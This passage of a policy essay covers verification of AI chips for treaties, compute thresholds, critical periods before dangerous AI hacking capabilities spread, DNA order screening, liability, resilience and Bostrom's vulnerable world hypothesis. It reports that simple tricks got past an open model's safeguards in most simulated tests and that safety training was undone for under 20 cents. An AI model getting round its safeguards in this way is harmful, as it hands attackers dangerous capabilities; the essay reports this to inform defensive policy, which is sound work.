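If the United States and China were ever willing to make such an agreement, each would have to trust checks on the other's chips. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI chips add a difficulty because some are in military data centres that neither country would want to open. Inspectors could check some things without a visit, using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales records.

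Neither country would trust a monitoring device that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own security processor for every AI chip. The two processors would run the same checks, and the chip would lock if their results differed. Aarne and Petrie think the project could survive even if this duplication raised the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The processors would still need a case whose design both countries trusted.

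A government with time and a good laboratory could break any such device, but Ansari argues that the devices do not have to be unbreakable. Nuclear inspectors rely on methods that reveal tampering, so a country that cheats runs a high risk of exposure, and AI chips could meet the same standard. But the tools most useful for a treaty, such as meters on the chip and proofs of what a training run involved, are also the furthest from ready. If two countries needed an agreement sooner, they could switch chips off. Inspectors could easily confirm that the chips had no power, but people would lose the use of the AI models that ran on them.

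### What a threshold misses

A developer could train a model just below a limit on training compute and make up the difference in ability by having the model reason for longer. Barnett concedes that governments might then have to monitor inference as well.

No workable threshold could catch someone who undermines a model's safety training, either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this for less than 20 cents. He also thinks restricting models can make matters worse by pushing people towards smuggled chips and private machines, where nobody sees what they do. A 2024 survey found public cloud centres with GPUs in only 30 countries, so people elsewhere often depend on downloadable models. Gomes would let the models circulate and build checks into chips instead, though this would not cover the gaming cards people already own. His position is closer to Aarne and Petrie's than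 to that of opponents of regulation.

Monitoring also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. A cloud company that has to identify its customers will learn who is working on what, and a program that flags ordinary research will cause delays. A chip that a government can disable from a distance gives that government power over every country that buys it. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between chips that enforce one set of published rules on all users and chips that let some authority shut down a particular user at its discretion. Other countries would have much more reason to fear the second kind.

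The threshold mostly determines how heavy these burdens are. At 10²⁶ FLOP, they would fall on a few very large companies, which can afford them. Many more developers would bear them at 10²³ FLOP, the level the European Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

### Whether new chips are enough

A government may not need to find every old chip, because new chips soon provide most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continued and every new chip had monitoring built in from today, unmonitored chips would make up 40% of the world's AI computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

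Aarne and Petrie think this could be enough to govern frontier AI. They would probably exempt gaming cards, as long as no single buyer could stockpile them. They expect the performance effect to keep monitored developers ahead of hidden ones, and the monitored developers' stronger models could help with defence. Rules could then follow the frontier as it moved, without holding back any capability for ever.

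Timing is a problem for this plan. If chips that meter their own use take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, they will arrive well after methods have improved a thousandfold, which takes about four years at the central estimate. Location checks could come much sooner.

A shrinking share can also still be a large amount of computing power. If each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the roughly 300,000 in documented smuggling cases could together complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about ten days. They are not all in one place, but better methods make each of them more useful every year.

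Monitoring new chips may be enough for contests between attackers and defenders, but not for dangers with a fixed threshold, because hidden developers will eventually reach it. Aarne and Petrie accept that even the compute in gaming cards might be a serious threat. In that case, they expect that governments would have to rely on the police and intelligence agencies, with help from AI, because recalling the cards would be impractical.

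## Protecting society against AI that anyone can obtain

Even if cheap hardware means that some dangerous capability will spread whatever regulators do, it won't reach everyone on the same day. Defenders can prepare during what Pilz and colleagues call the critical period, the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users.

### A timeline for one capability

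Hacking without human help is the best-documented case. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build a sophisticated cyberattack from start to finish by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. In August Zhipu AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

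| Date | Event | Who could use the capability |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| June 2026 | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations |
| August 2026 | Zhipu AI publishes GLM-5.3 | Anyone who can buy or rent several data-centre chips |
| April 2027 to April 2028 | A similar model fits on one gaming card, if home users stay one to two years behind | Anyone with a good gaming computer |

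Defenders had a head start of roughly four to five months, less than Anthropic had hoped for. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but the first open one arrived within three months.

The next model took about as long to match. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The two hack about equally well, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Another critical period has begun. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network that an earlier one never got through. If the usual lag of four to seven months holds, by about mid-2027 people will be able to download a model that can do this.

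Slowing only the leaders shortens the critical period if their followers advance independently, as in the earlier example of a small developer with a fixed budget. Followers who learn from the leaders slow down too. Suppose they normally catch up after *L* months, and a slowdown delays the leaders by *D* months and the followers by a fraction *f* of that. The critical period then lasts

*L* − (1 − *f*)*D*

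months. With a normal lag of five months and a slowdown of three, it shrinks to two months if the followers don't depend on the leaders at all, and to three and a half if *f* is one half. It stays at five only if the followers depend on the leaders completely. Nobody has measured *f*.

The slowdown does postpone the day when everyone has the capability, by six weeks if *f* is one half. This helps with preparations that don't require the new model, such as replacing a hospital's old computers. A leader can lengthen the critical period itself by keeping a finished model off the market while defenders use it, which also stops followers from training on its answers. Governments can slow the followers instead, for example with export controls.

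### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to organise these preparations by describing harm from AI as a chain of five events. A company develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Pacing, filters and restricted releases act on the first two links. Adaptation means reducing the harm from a capability at a given level of spread, so it acts on the last three.

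Bernardi and colleagues give the example of criminals who use AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal secrets. The company can make such emails harder to send by keeping staff contact details private (avoidance). It can let very few employees open the most sensitive files, so that criminals who fool an employee gain less (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that the thieves can't trust what they have stolen (remedy). For an attack on a power grid, remedies include backup generators in hospitals and regular practice at restarting the grid.

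Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep assessing new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. Carrying out the responses can take the longest. For example, societies took decades to act against smoking after its harm was widely understood. Their framework helps people think of defences but does not show which are good enough.

### Early warning and early access

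A warning about a dangerous AI capability doesn't block it, but it lets others know when to start preparing defenses. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz want governments to arrange for leading developers to share what they learn about such capabilities. A developer that already tests for a capability could pass on the result within days.

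Some capabilities could spread without any warning from the leading developers. AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, so a small laboratory might be the first to build a dangerous biological model. People can also make a model more capable after its release by giving it better tools or more time to reason. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an open model with only four billion parameters that performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers found a better way to combine its attempts. Such methods spread freely, so a five-month lead could shrink quickly.

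Early access lets defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Within about two months, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In November Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. The public gets the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Access to Mythos 5.2 spares biology researchers from filters that would block legitimate work.

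A company can open such a programme in weeks, but reaching everyone who needs it takes much longer. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the best security tools, and 200 is a tiny fraction of that. Governments can also restrict access in ways that shut out foreign defenders along with foreign attackers. In June the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

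### Repairing software

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Programmers would have had to fix almost 70 flaws a day to repair 10,000 between Mythos Preview's announcement and the end of August. According to the website Mostly Serious, they had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found when Anthropic published its first technical account of the model. Anthropic now considers checking, reporting and fixing flaws the bottleneck, and many of its partners also use Mythos to write the fixes.

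A fix can also show attackers where the flaw is, and GLM-5.3 used Firefox's published fixes to build attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) ran those experiments and, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call the time between publishing a fix and sending users the update the "patch gap". According to a Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), the model needed 12 to 48 hours to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

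Software companies can close most of the patch gap by sending users a fix as soon as they publish it. A browser can then update itself within days. But hospital scanners and water pumps may run old software for years, because their owners can't easily switch them off to test an update.

The months since GLM-5.3's release give some idea of how well society copes. In early autumn Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, since little seemed to have changed after GLM-5.3 came out. Then so many critical flaws were found that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his argument but is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He notes that a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack, for instance, also needs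 a victim to visit the page that carries it.

By the end of October, Lambert thought the chaos had been confined to organisations that run large digital products, which counts against the most alarming predictions. But defenders had used Mythos Preview for months before attackers got anything similar, so how defenders fared in October is weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

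A model can describe a dangerous virus, but someone still has to make it. Laboratories usually buy DNA from companies that synthesise it to order. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences. If there is a close match, an employee checks what the customer wants the DNA for. Screening can stop people who have the instructions but not the DNA, whichever model they used.

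Determined customers have got past the screening of DNA orders. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins that were most likely to work.

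A supplier can start screening within months, but customers can avoid it by finding a supplier that doesn't screen. Laws that cover every supplier in every country would take years. Governments could still require screening before the critical period starts because, unlike software repairs, it doesn't have to wait until a new model reveals the weakness.

### Liability

Liability makes people pay for harm they cause or carelessly allow. Depending on the law, it could apply to a software company that ignored a known flaw, a DNA supplier that didn't check its customers, or a developer that published a model's weights without testing the model. Lawsuits often take years, much longer than any critical period so far, but a clear rule can change behaviour as soon as it takes effect.

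Liability works on people who have something to lose. It won't deter a terrorist who expects to die, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. An American court would also struggle to collect damages from a developer in Beijing. Liability is therefore most useful for making suppliers and software companies carry out the other defences.

### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience should become central to how society manages AI risks, and call it the most neglected defence today. They expect AI to transform society and highly capable models to remain widely available, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

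Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that restricting access to AI gains a few months at most. Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading could work to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no such physical bottleneck. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, and then perhaps research and the movement of researchers. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these restrictions. Resilience relies on many separate defences, so a single failure does less damage.

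The main precedent cited for protecting society against widely available AI is the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down large websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws and by improving their testing and updates. Governments did not restrict computers in response. Programmers also built tools that found flaws far faster than any person could. These tools were free to everyone, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

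The precedent is only partly reassuring, because those tools found flaws but a skilled person still had to do most of the attack, while GLM-5.3 can carry out all of it. A few months are also more useful than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, since Glasswing's partners found their 10,000 flaws in about two months. The biggest weakness of their plan, as they admit, is that resilience needs legislators, government agencies, hospitals and small businesses to act together, and the US government is not good at organising this. Imposing rules on a few AI companies is much easier than coordinating all of these groups.

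### When one attacker is enough

Defences stop some attacks and miss others. Suppose a defence stops each attack with probability *b*, and there are *n* attacks a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − *b*^*n*

If a defence stops 99% of attacks and there are 100 a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. That would be an excellent result against bank fraud, because the bank would lose money about once a year instead of 100 times, but a single engineered pandemic would be a catastrophe. A careless user could also release a virus by accident.

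In some fields, attackers may keep the advantage even if defenders have better AI. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Software companies can copy a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were unusually fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval.

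Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker with the right information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that defenders can act at each of these points. Three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99.9%. With 100 attacks a year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year would fall to about 10%, which is still far too high for a pandemic. With one attack a year, the chance would be 0.1%.

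For this kind of danger, keeping a capability from spreading is worthwhile even if it only works for a while, because fewer people will attempt an attack in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to restrict capabilities that strongly favour attackers, and perhaps stop some research. They would consider the same measures for AI that nobody can control, since defenders couldn't safely use it either.

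### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version of this worry in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one more through luck than caution. Nuclear bombs need rare materials and a large industry, but if anyone could have made one by heating sand in a microwave oven, he thinks civilisation would probably not have survived.

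Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are strongly illegal. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of cooperation. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis might be true.

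One response Bostrom considers is surveillance of everyone. In his illustration, each person wears an ironically named "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom thinks governments might need to be able to set up something like this quickly, but he does not recommend that they introduce it now.

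Staffing a system that watched all eight billion people might be manageable if AI did most of the watching, though people often object that it would be impossible. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, it would raise 800,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, about 17,000 officers working eight-hour days could check them all. Recognising the danger would be harder, because nobody would have recordings of an attack that used a new technology.

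The more serious objection is that a government could abuse this system to crush any opposition, perhaps permanently. A permanent global tyranny might be as bad as the disaster the system was supposed to prevent. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. Anyone deciding whether to build the system would have to compare the danger of tyranny with the danger of a black ball, and nobody knows the probability of either.

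Another reply is that the urn is a poor model, because some inventions make others less dangerous. A virus that would devastate today's world might do much less harm in one with clean indoor air and very fast vaccine production. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to come first, but he doubts that people can steer research well enough to rely on this alone.

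Governments can also monitor dangerous materials instead of people. Screening DNA orders intrudes much less on private life than a camera around everyone's neck. Screening works only while people have to buy DNA from suppliers that a government can find, but laboratories can already buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of it. While only a few companies make these machines, governments could require them to build screening into each one, much as U.S. Robots built the Laws into its robots.
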